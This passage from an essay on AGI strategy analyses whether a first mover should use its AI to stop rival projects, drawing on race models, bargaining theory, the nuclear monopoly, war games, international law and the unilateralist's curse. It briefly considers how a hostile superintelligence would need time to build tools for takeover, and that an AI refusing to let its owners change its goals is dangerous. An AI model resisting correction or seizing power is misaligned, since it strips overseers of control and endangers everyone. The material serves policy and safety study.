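The table assumes that methods keep improving at the same speed during a halt, which is unlikely. MIRI measured *catch-up* progress, which is how quickly people learn to reproduce existing results with less computing power. One way is distillation, which means training a model to copy a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance for about 3% of the training compute. But if a halt began before anyone had built a dangerous system, there would be no such system to copy, and the highest rates in the table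 would overstate the danger.

If rivals got hold of the outputs of a first mover's AGI, they could train on them and might catch up quickly. The first mover therefore has a strong reason to keep its AGI secret, even from people it would like to reassure.

Many improvements also matter only in large training runs. In experiments comparing modern transformers with LSTMs, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A cap that kept runs small would deny developers some of these gains. For a run of 10²³ operations, the estimated gain is about 2.2-fold a year, but that figure is extrapolated over five orders of magnitude from small experiments. At that rate, the cap in the example would last almost six years.

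Researchers also need computing power to find better algorithms. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argued that most past improvements would never have happened if computing power had stayed expensive, because people find them by trial and error. On this view, a halt that limited experiments as well as final training runs would slow *g* a great deal. Another participant thought hardware limits would still fail eventually.

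AI could make the cap fail sooner by doing the research itself. The essay's author thinks a shortage of computing power would probably prevent a runaway acceleration, but gives about a 15% chance that automated research could improve efficiency roughly 100,000-fold in a year. If that happened during a halt, the cap would last less than five months.

### How soon the next project arrives

A first mover has to act before its rivals reach the same point. In May, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports both this finding and one from October, when the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

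The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that public benchmarks may understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, close to the American lead over China of about seven months. Developers also use their best models internally before releasing them, which adds to their lead.

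The 2026 figures are closest to Yudkowsky's shortest guess, six months. They also suggest that a first mover would soon have to stop far more than a few companies. Once somebody publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone with enough hardware can run it, and destroying the developer's data centre won't delete the copies.

But these gaps are between models that are already public. The last step to AGI may be much harder for a follower that lacks the necessary computing power, or that has nothing to copy because the leader keeps its model private. The gap could also grow if AI speeds up the leader's own research. Four to eight months is a reasonable estimate of a first mover's lead if present trends continue, but AGI might well change them.

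The first mover may also need longer than that to act. The engineer who warned about backups had worked on hardware and software systems, and thought advocates of pivotal acts greatly underestimated how long it takes to build things. In his experience, finding a solution was less than 1% of the work. An AGI that designed nanomachines would still need new factories, and people to build them. It would have to test its designs, find out why they failed and try again. Before the chip shortage of the early 2020s, ordinary electronic parts took 12 to 15 weeks to arrive, so one order could use up most of a four-month lead. During the shortage, some parts took a year.

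Secrecy would be difficult too. A company that spent billions on an unexplained factory would attract attention from competitors, who would try to hire its engineers, and probably from its own government.

The engineer's argument is strongest against plans that depend on new machines. An AGI might do more with software or persuasion, although he doubted that either would stop every project in every country. The same delays would hold back a hostile AGI, so the first dangerous system might not be able to kill everyone immediately. This would give other people longer to respond, and the first mover less reason to hurry. He claimed only that a superintelligence would have to spend time building the tools to take over, not that it could never do so.

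### When a successful stop buys little time

Even an AI that permanently shut down every rival project might not give its owners much time. One participant in the online discussion describes an AI that does this and also prevents anyone from building an AI that misses its intended goal. In this scenario, people still have to choose a goal for the sovereign AI that will eventually take over, and some internal pressure forces them to choose quickly.

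Such pressure could come, for example, from people in charge who fear a coup, or from voters who refuse to wait while others die of diseases that a sovereign AI could cure. In the example, only one of the proposed goals has a serious flaw, and nobody has noticed it. With that goal, the AI would combine everyone's preferences in a way that sounds fair but leads it to build a successor that reduces both suffering and the number of people. Everyone would be comfortable, but humanity would die out over a few dozen generations.

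Another participant objected that an act that doesn't provide ample time is by definition not pivotal. Others replied that Arbital's definition is broader. The author agreed to change the post's title but kept the argument. He thinks people should start studying now what a sovereign AI ought to aim for, because they can't count on having time later.

The scenario assumes the internal pressure without showing how likely it is. If the people in charge could agree to wait, they might have decades. But attacking rival projects can't produce that political agreement, and while they waited, they would have to persuade the world to accept the rule of a group that had just stopped everyone else by force.

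## How rivals would respond to a project that might stop them

A project would need months or years to prepare to stop its rivals, and they could use that time to respond. They might hurry and take bigger risks, attack the project, steal its work or offer it a deal. So a plan to prevent rivals from building AGI carelessly could push them into doing so, or could start a war before anyone had AGI.

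### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens if rivals hurry. Several teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, and each chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 1 − *e* if another team's does, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the teams don't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, each thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

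Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it wins, the risk of disaster is ε higher, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/*n*. The teams settle at the safety level where the gain equals the loss, *s* = µ/(*en*), or at complete safety if this formula gives more than 1.

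Under the formula, a crowded race is more dangerous. With more teams, each is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, but cutting corners still improves its chances just as much. Enmity also makes teams less careful, because they have more to lose if another team wins. Teams are more careful when µ is high, because skill then mostly decides the race and they gain little by skimping on safety.

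Surprisingly, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. Suppose everyone's capability is public and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the runner-up must choose a level just below *s* − Δ to overtake it. The runner-up prefers this to losing if *s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently if *s* > Δ/*e*. The leader therefore keeps its safety level no higher than Δ/*e*, so that the runner-up won't try to overtake it. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader accepts a 70% chance of disaster.

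These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give when µ is 2:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

There are exceptions. If skill matters little and enmity is low, making every team's capability public can be safer than having each team know only its own. And when each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat many others. With µ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five.

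A team that plans to shut down its rivals gives them a strong reason to fear its success, as Critch argued about fear between laboratories. In the model, this fear raises *e*. Nobody knows by how much, but for five teams that know nothing about any team's capability, including their own, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 triples the risk.

Armstrong and colleagues thought the AI research of 2013 resembled the case where nobody knows anything, since no one could tell how hard AI would be to build. Developers can now compare their models on public benchmarks, so they are probably closer to the riskier right-hand column. The percentages aren't forecasts, though, because the teams in the model choose once, can't attack each other and can't stay out of the race.

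### When holding back is the best reply

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, considers two states that can choose not to race. It assumes, as advocates of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. It argues that racing is extremely dangerous if these assumptions are true.

A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has good reason to attack first. The very fast AI progress needed to threaten that deterrent would also make the state running the project more likely to lose control of its AI. Whoever controlled the AI would be as dominant at home as abroad, which would make a coup much easier.

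*The Manhattan Trap* describes three ways the US could race without a serious risk of war. China might not realise what superintelligence can do, but then there would be no race to win. The US might keep its project secret, but that is unlikely because the project would need enormous data centres. Or China might think it has a good chance of winning, but that requires a race so close that nobody has time to spare for safety. Better security doesn't solve the problem, because a rival that can't steal the research has more reason to bomb the data centres.

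If all this is right, each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. It differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. The payoff table in the paper seems to have two numbers the wrong way round, since as printed it makes restraint the best choice even against a rival that races. With those two exchanged, a state's payoffs are:

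| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **It races** | 2 | 1 |

If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *t*, its expected payoff is 10*t* from holding back and 1 + *t* from racing. Holding back is better if *t* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so the two states need only a little trust. But this depends on mutual restraint being worth 10. If it were worth 3, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would hold back, and if it were worth less than 2, they would be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

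So the argument works only on leaders who think winning the race is dangerous for the winner. The paper gives the example of a US government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if the US doesn't. If it considers losing control no worse than Chinese dominance, it goes ahead, despite what it believes is a 10% risk of human extinction. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10%. A government that put its own risk of losing control at 1% would hold back only if it were almost certain that China would too.

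### Why a dominant state's promises are hard to believe

A first mover could try to reassure its rivals by promising to do nothing worse than stop their AGI projects. The rivals might not believe this promise, for reasons that political scientists who study war have explained well.

In 1995 James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so there should be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) distinguishes two reasons they may fail to reach it. They may disagree about who would win, because each has private information and a motive to bluff. Or they may know which deal they want but be unable to ensure that both will keep to it later.

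The second reason, the commitment problem, matters more here. Suppose everything that two states might fight over is worth 1. If the lagging state attacks now, it wins with probability *p* and loses *c* in the fighting, so it can expect *p* − *c*. If it waits, it can expect to keep a share *q* after the leader becomes dominant. It prefers to attack if *p* − *c* is greater than *q*. With *p* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, an attack is worth 0.2, so it attacks if it expects to keep less than a fifth.

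If the leader's costs are also 0.3, it too can expect only 0.2 from this war, and the two states together waste 0.6. Both would do better if the leader kept 0.7 and gave the other 0.3. But once the leader has a decisive advantage, it could easily win a later war, so it no longer needs to give anything away. As Powell puts it, if power shifts far and fast enough, "the once-weak bargainer is certain to want to renege". The lagging state expects this, so it attacks while it still has a chance.

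The first mover has the same problem in reverse once it has AGI. Its rivals can promise not to build unsafe systems, but it expects them to catch up within months, and then it can't hold them to their promise. That gives it a reason to act while it is ahead, so a unilateral pivotal act is a preventive attack by the temporarily stronger side.

#### What a credible guarantee would change

In the example, an imperfect guarantee can prevent the war. Suppose the leader promises 0.3, and the lagging state expects to get nothing if the leader breaks the promise. The lagging state does better by waiting than by attacking if it thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to keep its word. If the leader promises 0.5, that threshold falls to 40%.

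Doubts that AGI will make the leader dominant also make an attack less likely. If the lagging state expects to keep nothing if the leader becomes dominant and half of everything otherwise, it attacks only if it thinks dominance is more than 60% likely. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes this kind of doubt as the most hopeful situation. China might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the US will get one, that the US would use it to destroy China's independence, or that it would last. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack.

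If China is sure that the US is about to become dominant, Patell and Guest think almost nothing would reassure it completely. They consider several kinds of guarantee:

- **A public promise.** Breaking it would damage America's reputation, but a country that dominated the world might not need a good reputation.
- **Money spent now to show good intentions.** An aggressive government would spend it just as readily, because it has even more to gain from avoiding an early attack.
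- **Assets in escrow.** The US would get them back only if it kept its word. This gives it a material reason to behave, but world domination may be worth more than any deposit.
- **AI that can't or won't help to threaten other countries.** This would remove the option entirely, but nobody knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Rivals would also have to check that the US had no secret AI, that the refusal would carry over to later models, and that ordinary research hadn't produced weapons that worked without the AI.

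Governments also change, so a rival that trusts today's president may still wonder what his successor would want, or what he himself would want after a few years of unlimited power.

The last kind of guarantee conflicts directly with a pivotal act. Patell and Guest suggest that US developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules their models learn to follow. An AI that reliably obeyed such a rule would refuse to disable a data centre in China. The US couldn't honestly convince the owners of foreign AGI projects that it is unable to stop them by force while keeping the ability to do so.

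Promising a rival a generous share also won't reassure it if it fears the AI itself. If China thinks an American superintelligence will kill everyone, the size of the share Washington promises won't matter.

#### Whether a rival would really attack

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that a rival would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. An attack might also fail, and it would risk nuclear war over something that looks harmless. In the example, this makes *c* greater than *p*, so an attack has negative value. Patell and Guest place a RAND study by Burdette and colleagues at the sceptical end of the literature on preventive war over AI, and the proponents of MAIM at the other.

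But Rendall and colleagues point out that the US risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival could see that the leader's AIs were rapidly improving themselves. Uncertainty about AI could also make both sides think they would win, especially if one had secretly hacked the other's weapons. And a race would add to the tension over Taiwan, where the two countries already have a reason to fight.

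The effect of openness is harder to predict. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises an argument he made with Alexandre Debs that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military programmes that states choose to start. If rivals could clearly see a state making that choice, it would expect them to attack and wouldn't start the programme, so there would be no war. Yet in Armstrong's race model, teams that can see each other take more risks. The results differ because the states can attack a rival's programme, whereas the teams can only speed up their own. Companies also have commercial reasons to build AGI, so a visible project might go ahead even if its government would rather not provoke anybody.

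### The American nuclear monopoly

The US was the only country with atomic bombs from the summer of 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August 1949. This monopoly is the closest historical parallel to a first mover with a temporary lead over its rivals, and some well-known people wanted the US to use its lead.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times between 1945 and 1948 that the US and its allies should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. He expected the threat to work but was prepared to go to war if it didn't. He later denied having said this, then admitted it in a 1959 television interview. The mathematician John von Neumann, who advised the US government on weapons, went further. According to a magazine article published after he died, he said in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow,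 he would ask why not today. By then the US had lost its monopoly on atomic weapons, but it still had far more of them than the Soviet Union.

The US government didn't follow this advice, for several reasons. It had only about nine atomic bombs in mid-1946, thirteen a year later and fifty in mid-1948, and it didn't know where many Soviet facilities were. The Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe in response. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that even a successful atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities wouldn't by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The government also thought it had more time, because the CIA thought the Soviets would most likely get a bomb in 1953. Many officials also thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong and that Americans wouldn't support it. NSC-68, a major policy review in 1950, rejected preventive war on both practical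 and moral grounds.

#### The Baruch Plan

The US tried to reach an agreement instead. On 14 June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented its plan to the United Nations. A new international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from uranium mines to the plants that made bomb material. It would license and inspect all other atomic activities. Countries that broke the rules would be punished, and no member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. Once the system was working, the US would stop making bombs and give up the ones it had.

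Five days later Andrei Gromyko made the Soviet counter-offer. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, then work out controls. The veto would stay. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not proceed without Soviet consent.

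Both governments faced the commitment problem. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own work while the US still had bombs, and to trust Washington to give them up later. The Soviet Union also expected to be outvoted in the new authority. Gromyko's plan required the US to destroy its bombs first and trust Moscow to accept inspections afterwards.

A better offer might not have succeeded. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, two weeks after Hiroshima, and Soviet spies had obtained the American design, which the first Soviet bomb closely copied. He caught up instead of attacking or signing, an option the formula leaves out. A lagging state that expects to be level again in a few years can accept a small share until then, so the possibility of catching up makes war less likely. A first mover that tries to prevent its rivals from ever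 catching up gives them less reason to wait.

#### How far the comparison with AGI goes

In some ways the two situations are very similar. The monopoly was bound to be short, and the leader overestimated how long it would last, by about four years in the CIA's case. Theft helped the rival catch up. The leading country offered to share control, but on terms that kept it ahead until the end. The entente strategy, which asks China to give up the competition in return for a share of the benefits, would probably look much the same to Beijing.

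But AGI could be much more useful to a first mover than the atomic bomb was. An AGI might improve itself and locate every rival project, which thirteen atomic bombs couldn't do, so the military weakness that held Washington back might not apply. However, the US could have attacked the Soviet Union in 1946 without fear of nuclear retaliation, and neither the US nor China could attack the other that way today. The Americans also didn't have to worry that their weapon would turn on them, as an AGI with its own goals might.

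The biggest difference is that the world survived when the attempt to stop the rival failed. The Soviet Union got the bomb, and the two countries deterred each other for forty years. Russell and von Neumann underestimated how well deterrence might work, although the world came close to nuclear war more than once. If a single unaligned AGI would kill everyone, restraint like Washington's would be a mistake unless something else stopped the rival. The 1940s are a good argument against a preventive attack if AGI turns out to be a powerful weapon that several states can hold without disaster.

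### War games and formal studies

No AGI race has yet run to its end, so researchers have used role-playing games to study how one might go. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) report that facilitators of 43 games over four years found that races were destabilising, that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation, and that companies' interests were hard to reconcile with those of their governments.

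According to *The Manhattan Trap*, the runners-up in these games regularly ended up in direct military conflict. They were likely to feel justified in attacking because no treaty governed what the winner could do to them. This supports the idea that rivals fear what a dominant state will do more than they fear the technology itself. But the findings are the facilitators' impressions rather than data from a controlled experiment, and players may start wars more readily than presidents do.

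*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants advise the US president on how to respond to a Chinese project. They learn that China has started a $200 billion programme to build AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for the government's help.

The participants disagreed about how much it would matter if China built AGI first, and this largely determined what they recommended. Those who thought the first AGI would bring a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which the government could carry out only by bypassing its usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some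 of the US lead to reach an understanding with China. As the trust dilemma would suggest, people who saw winning as dangerous were more willing to hold back. This is also a problem for a project that advertises its power to stop everyone else, because it would be persuading its rivals that the first AGI brings a lasting advantage.

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) ran another RAND exercise four times. In it, rogue AI agents launched a global cyberattack, and the participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. A government that mistook a pivotal act for an attack by another state, or the reverse, could retaliate against the wrong target.

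*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models several versions of the race as games, with the likely actions and payoffs of different strategies, to clarify the risks and possible routes to cooperation. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before AGI. One contributor, Sarah Kreps, argues that getting through that period faster could make relations more stable. Her advice is nearly the opposite of that in *The Manhattan Trap*, and the games can't show which is right because their designers have to assume how powerful the first AGI will be.

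## Who would have the right to stop the others

A company that sabotages a rival's AI project commits a crime, however good its reasons. In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to deliberately damage someone else's computers without authorisation, and many other countries have similar laws. The company could plead necessity, arguing that it broke the law to prevent something worse. But courts generally accept this only if the danger was imminent and the accused had no lawful way to prevent it. A company that had spent months preparing its attack would struggle to explain why it hadn't gone to the authorities instead.

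A government can order its own AI companies to stop, if necessary by passing a new law. It has no such authority over projects abroad, where international law limits what it may do.

### Force between states

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter requires states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against each other. Bombing a foreign data centre, or threatening to, would normally break this rule. The ban on threats is a problem for MAIM, which relies on them.

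In *Attacking Big Data*, an article for the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen list three exceptions to the ban on force between states. A state may use force against another with that state's consent, with authorisation from the UN Security Council, or in self-defence against an armed attack.

Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before the attack comes. Many start from an incident in 1837, when British militia crossed the Niagara River and destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was helping Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later told the British they had to show that their need for self-defence was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

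According to Middle East Eye, the international lawyer Marko Milanovic distinguishes three readings of the right to self-defence. On the strictest, a state may use force only after an attack. On the middle reading, it may also act against an imminent attack. An attack can count as imminent because it is about to happen, or because the attacker intends and is able to carry it out and this is the last chance to stop it. On the broadest reading, a state may use force to prevent a threat that might develop later. Milanovic and many other international lawyers consider such preventive force unlawful under the Charter.

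The 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites tested these readings. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, argues that under the "last chance" reading Israel had to show that Iran's leaders had irrevocably committed themselves to launching a nuclear attack once they had the weapon, and that Israel had no later opportunity to act and no peaceful alternative. The blog found no public evidence of either condition. The Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel's Action Against Iran Under International Law* concludes instead that Israel lawfully responded to an imminent attack. According to Just Security, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates condemned the strikes, while the US, France and Germany reaffirmed Israel's right to defend itself.

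The case for attacking an AGI project is weaker under this law than the case for attacking Iran. A state might be able to show that it had a last chance to act, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once copies have spread. But it would also have to show that its rival intended to attack, and the developers Yudkowsky worries about would kill people by mistake. Corn and Jensen conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the US.

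Hendrycks and Khoja defend sabotage as self-defence partly by claiming that pursuing dominance through superintelligence "can be considered an act of war". This goes far beyond the usual meaning of an armed attack, because a state that is only building a very capable AI has not attacked anyone. The claim is most plausible if the state has said it will use its AI to subdue others.

International law leaves more room for hacking. Corn and Jensen think a state could corrupt a rival's AI training data without using force in the legal sense. The operation might still be unlawful if it coerced the other state in matters that are its own to decide. Countries also disagree about whether minor cyber operations violate sovereignty. Lawfare explains that Britain does not accept that international law contains a separate rule against them.

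A state might be able to slow a rival's project lawfully. Stopping it for good would probably take much more destructive sabotage, which is more likely to count as force. Many lawyers argue that the Stuxnet worm was a use of force, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has officially taken that position.

### What the Security Council could authorise

Article 39 lets the Security Council act against any "threat to the peace" without waiting for an armed attack, and the Council could decide that an unsafe AGI project is such a threat. It could then order UN members to impose economic sanctions or cut communications with the country under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42 if those measures would be inadequate. Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, so the Council could impose a halt even on countries that had never signed a treaty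 about AI. It did something similar in 2004, when Resolution 1540 required all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists.

A UN Security Council decision to authorise sanctions or force needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the UK or the US. Under the UN Charter, a country involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully, but not when it votes on sanctions or force. The US and China could therefore each veto action against their own projects, which are the most advanced in the world. Authorisation is realistic only against a project in another country, or if both the US and China want a halt.

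An alliance can't substitute its own vote for the UN Security Council's, because Article 53 of the UN Charter bars regional organisations from taking enforcement action without the Council's authorisation. Members of a treaty can agree in advance to inspections and perhaps even to force on their own territory, but they can't consent on behalf of countries outside the treaty. To legally bomb a data centre in one of those countries, members of MIRI's proposed treaty would still need the Council's approval or a valid claim of self-defence.

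### The moral case for acting without consent

An illegal act can still be right. Someone who breaks into a burning house to save a child doesn't need the owner's permission. Most people also think it is permissible to use force against someone who is about to kill others, even through recklessness, such as a man firing a gun into a crowd for fun. If a project has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 800 million. Its owners are imposing that risk without people's consent, so they are in a poor position to object to being stopped without their own.

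Soares reluctantly defends acting without consent. In *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* (Soares, 2022), he writes that a competent worldwide collaboration would be much better. Since none exists, he thinks the job "falls to whoever happens to find themselves at ground zero".

Defensive force is usually justified only if the danger is real and the force is necessary, and a pivotal act may not meet these conditions. Nobody has seen an AGI kill anyone, and informed people's estimates of the risk range from about 1% to near certainty. Force is unnecessary if an agreement could stop the project in time. A commenter on Soares's post thought that AI might go from matching top scientists to far surpassing them in only one to five years, and that this would be too short for slowly building new international institutions. Another commenter replied that countries have negotiated arms-control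 agreements in less than five years. Britain proposed the ban on biological weapons in 1968, and countries signed it in 1972.

A pivotal act could also harm bystanders. Hospitals and banks use the same kinds of data centres as AI companies, and an AGI that burned every GPU would destroy equipment belonging to millions of people who have nothing to do with AGI. If the target's government retaliated, many more people could die. A defender might accept these harms to prevent extinction, but that requires confidence that extinction would otherwise have occurred.

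If self-defence justifies force against a careless rival, it also justifies force against a first mover whose AGI only just meets Yudkowsky's standard of a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Both would be imposing a lethal risk on everyone without their consent. The first mover can answer that its AI is safer, but the rival will probably believe the same about its own. They need someone else to judge between them, which is a strong reason for a shared decision even if one accepts the argument from rescue.

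### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning projects can be dangerous even if each one is fairly reliable. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several agents who could each take some drastic step alone. Each agent wants to do good and takes the step if it judges the step to be beneficial. If the step is actually harmful, it will still happen if even one agent wrongly judges it beneficial, and this becomes more likely as the number of agents grows.

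The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could produce an enormously powerful explosion. At first he decided to tell no one, but when war broke out he told colleagues because he feared that Germany was building a bomb. By one account, this set off Britain's atomic bomb project. Rotblat later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Fear of a rival's project might mislead an AGI company in the same way.

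Suppose *N* projects could each intervene against the others, and each independently has a probability *p* of wrongly judging that it should. The chance that at least one wrongly acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. For five projects with a 10% chance each, that is about 41%. If a majority has to agree, at least three of the five must make the mistake, and the chance falls to 0.9%.

Requiring agreement has a cost when intervention really is needed. If each project sees the need with 90% probability, all five will see it only 59% of the time. The three rules compare as follows:

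| Rule | Chance of intervening when it is wrong | Chance of intervening when it is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one project may act | 41% | More than 99.9% |
| Three of the five must agree | 0.9% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

Bostrom and colleagues count vetoes as another form of the curse, because one overly pessimistic member can block something good. The Security Council is one of their examples. Its five permanent members roughly match the last row of the table, even without counting their conflicting interests.

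These results assume that the projects' mistakes are independent, which they probably wouldn't be. AI companies hire from the same small group of researchers, read the same papers and run similar tests. Suppose half of each project's 10% chance of error comes from mistakes they would all make together. A majority would then wrongly intervene about 5% of the time instead of 0.9%. If all their mistakes were shared, the chance of a wrongful intervention would be 10% under every rule. A panel that included people with different training and interests would be a better safeguard than one made up only of AI companies.

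Advocates of a pivotal act can object that the two kinds of mistake aren't equally bad. If intervention is as likely to be needed as not, letting any project act is better than majority rule only if a missed intervention is at least 47 times as bad as a mistaken one. Someone who compares extinction with a limited war might accept that ratio. But if majority voting is impossible and the only alternative is to give every project a veto, letting any project act is better even if a missed intervention is only slightly worse than a mistaken one. Setting up a workable voting system in advance would therefore weaken the case for acting alone.

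#### What a project could do without a vote

Secrecy or competition law may prevent projects from discussing their plans, but Bostrom and colleagues show that each could still correct for the unilateralist's curse by being more cautious. A project should ask what the evidence would suggest if it were the only one that wanted to act, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In their example, the value of the step and the error in each agent's estimate both have a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can act, it should do so when its estimate is above 0. The threshold rises to 0.54 if two agents can act and to 1 if four can.

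They also suggest deferring to existing laws or acting only if one thinks a majority of the others would approve. A project that followed this advice would have to treat its rivals' objections as evidence against its plan. That is reasonable if the rivals object out of concern for the common good, but they also object because they don't want to be shut down.

The curse also applies to building AGI. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly believing that their AGI is safe, the chance that at least one releases a dangerous AGI is also 41%. The curse therefore supports some kind of collective control over AGI projects rather than no intervention at all.

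#### Whether history favours people who act alone

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that people who defy the majority have done a great deal of good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support their principle. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They suggest that a vote might have gone Ellsberg's way if it had included the public. They also answer that people may remember the successes of defiance better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to independent action that the curse did some good by offsetting this.

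Such cases are weak evidence about pivotal acts, because people could survive the failures and learn from them, whereas a failed pivotal act could kill everyone. In 1859, for example, Thomas Austin released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, and their descendants destroyed huge areas of farmland, but people could live with the damage.

### After a successful act

Even a justified pivotal act that worked perfectly would leave the AI's owners with enormous power. To keep rivals from starting again, they would have to know what every large data centre was doing and be able to overcome any government that protected one. An AI that made this possible could probably also keep its owners in power.

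Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to fight for them and run the country, and those others can refuse. AI that could replace soldiers and officials would remove this check. The paper identifies three main risks: AI systems loyal to a leader instead of to the law, secret loyalties built into systems that others rely on, and a small group's exclusive access to AI abilities such as weapons design and hacking. A unilateral pivotal act creates the third risk deliberately, since its purpose is to prevent anyone else from having a comparable AI.

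An AI that accepts correction is safer in one respect but can be easier to misuse. *Misalignment or misuse?* points out that such an AI can be redirected to new purposes. An AI that keeps following its operators as their wishes change is more useful to a tyrant than one with fixed goals. Developers could try to align the AI with everybody's interests instead, but whoever can retrain it might replace those goals. Developers could also train it to resist misuse, but an AI that refuses to let its owners change its goals is dangerous if the goals are wrong. A task AGI is supposed to accept correction, so the world's safety would depend heavily on who gave it orders.

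Soares agrees that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He wants the group only to end the immediate danger, then pass the larger decisions to some process that lets people's moral views continue to develop. He compares locking in today's values to the Romans fixing theirs for the next two thousand years. He thinks humanity could take its time over these decisions once nobody could destroy the world with AGI.

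He is fairly optimistic that the people in charge would do this. He thinks a team able to align an AGI would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people are more likely to see why they should give up control. He says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid imposing their own values. He also guesses that an AI that did what he would want after much more thought would produce nearly the same result as one that did what all of humanity would want after much more thought.

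The last claim may be true, but nobody else can check it. His other reasons concern alignment researchers, who may not be giving the orders. A chief executive or a president could take over the project, or dismiss the researchers once the AGI worked. Technical skill is also a poor guide to how someone will behave with unlimited power.

The owners may also be unable to end the danger without settling other questions. They would have to decide which AI research to ban, how much surveillance to impose and when the emergency was over. These are political decisions, and some would be hard to reverse. One reader of Soares's post argued that leaving future people free to choose also leaves them free to torture, so even staying neutral has moral consequences.

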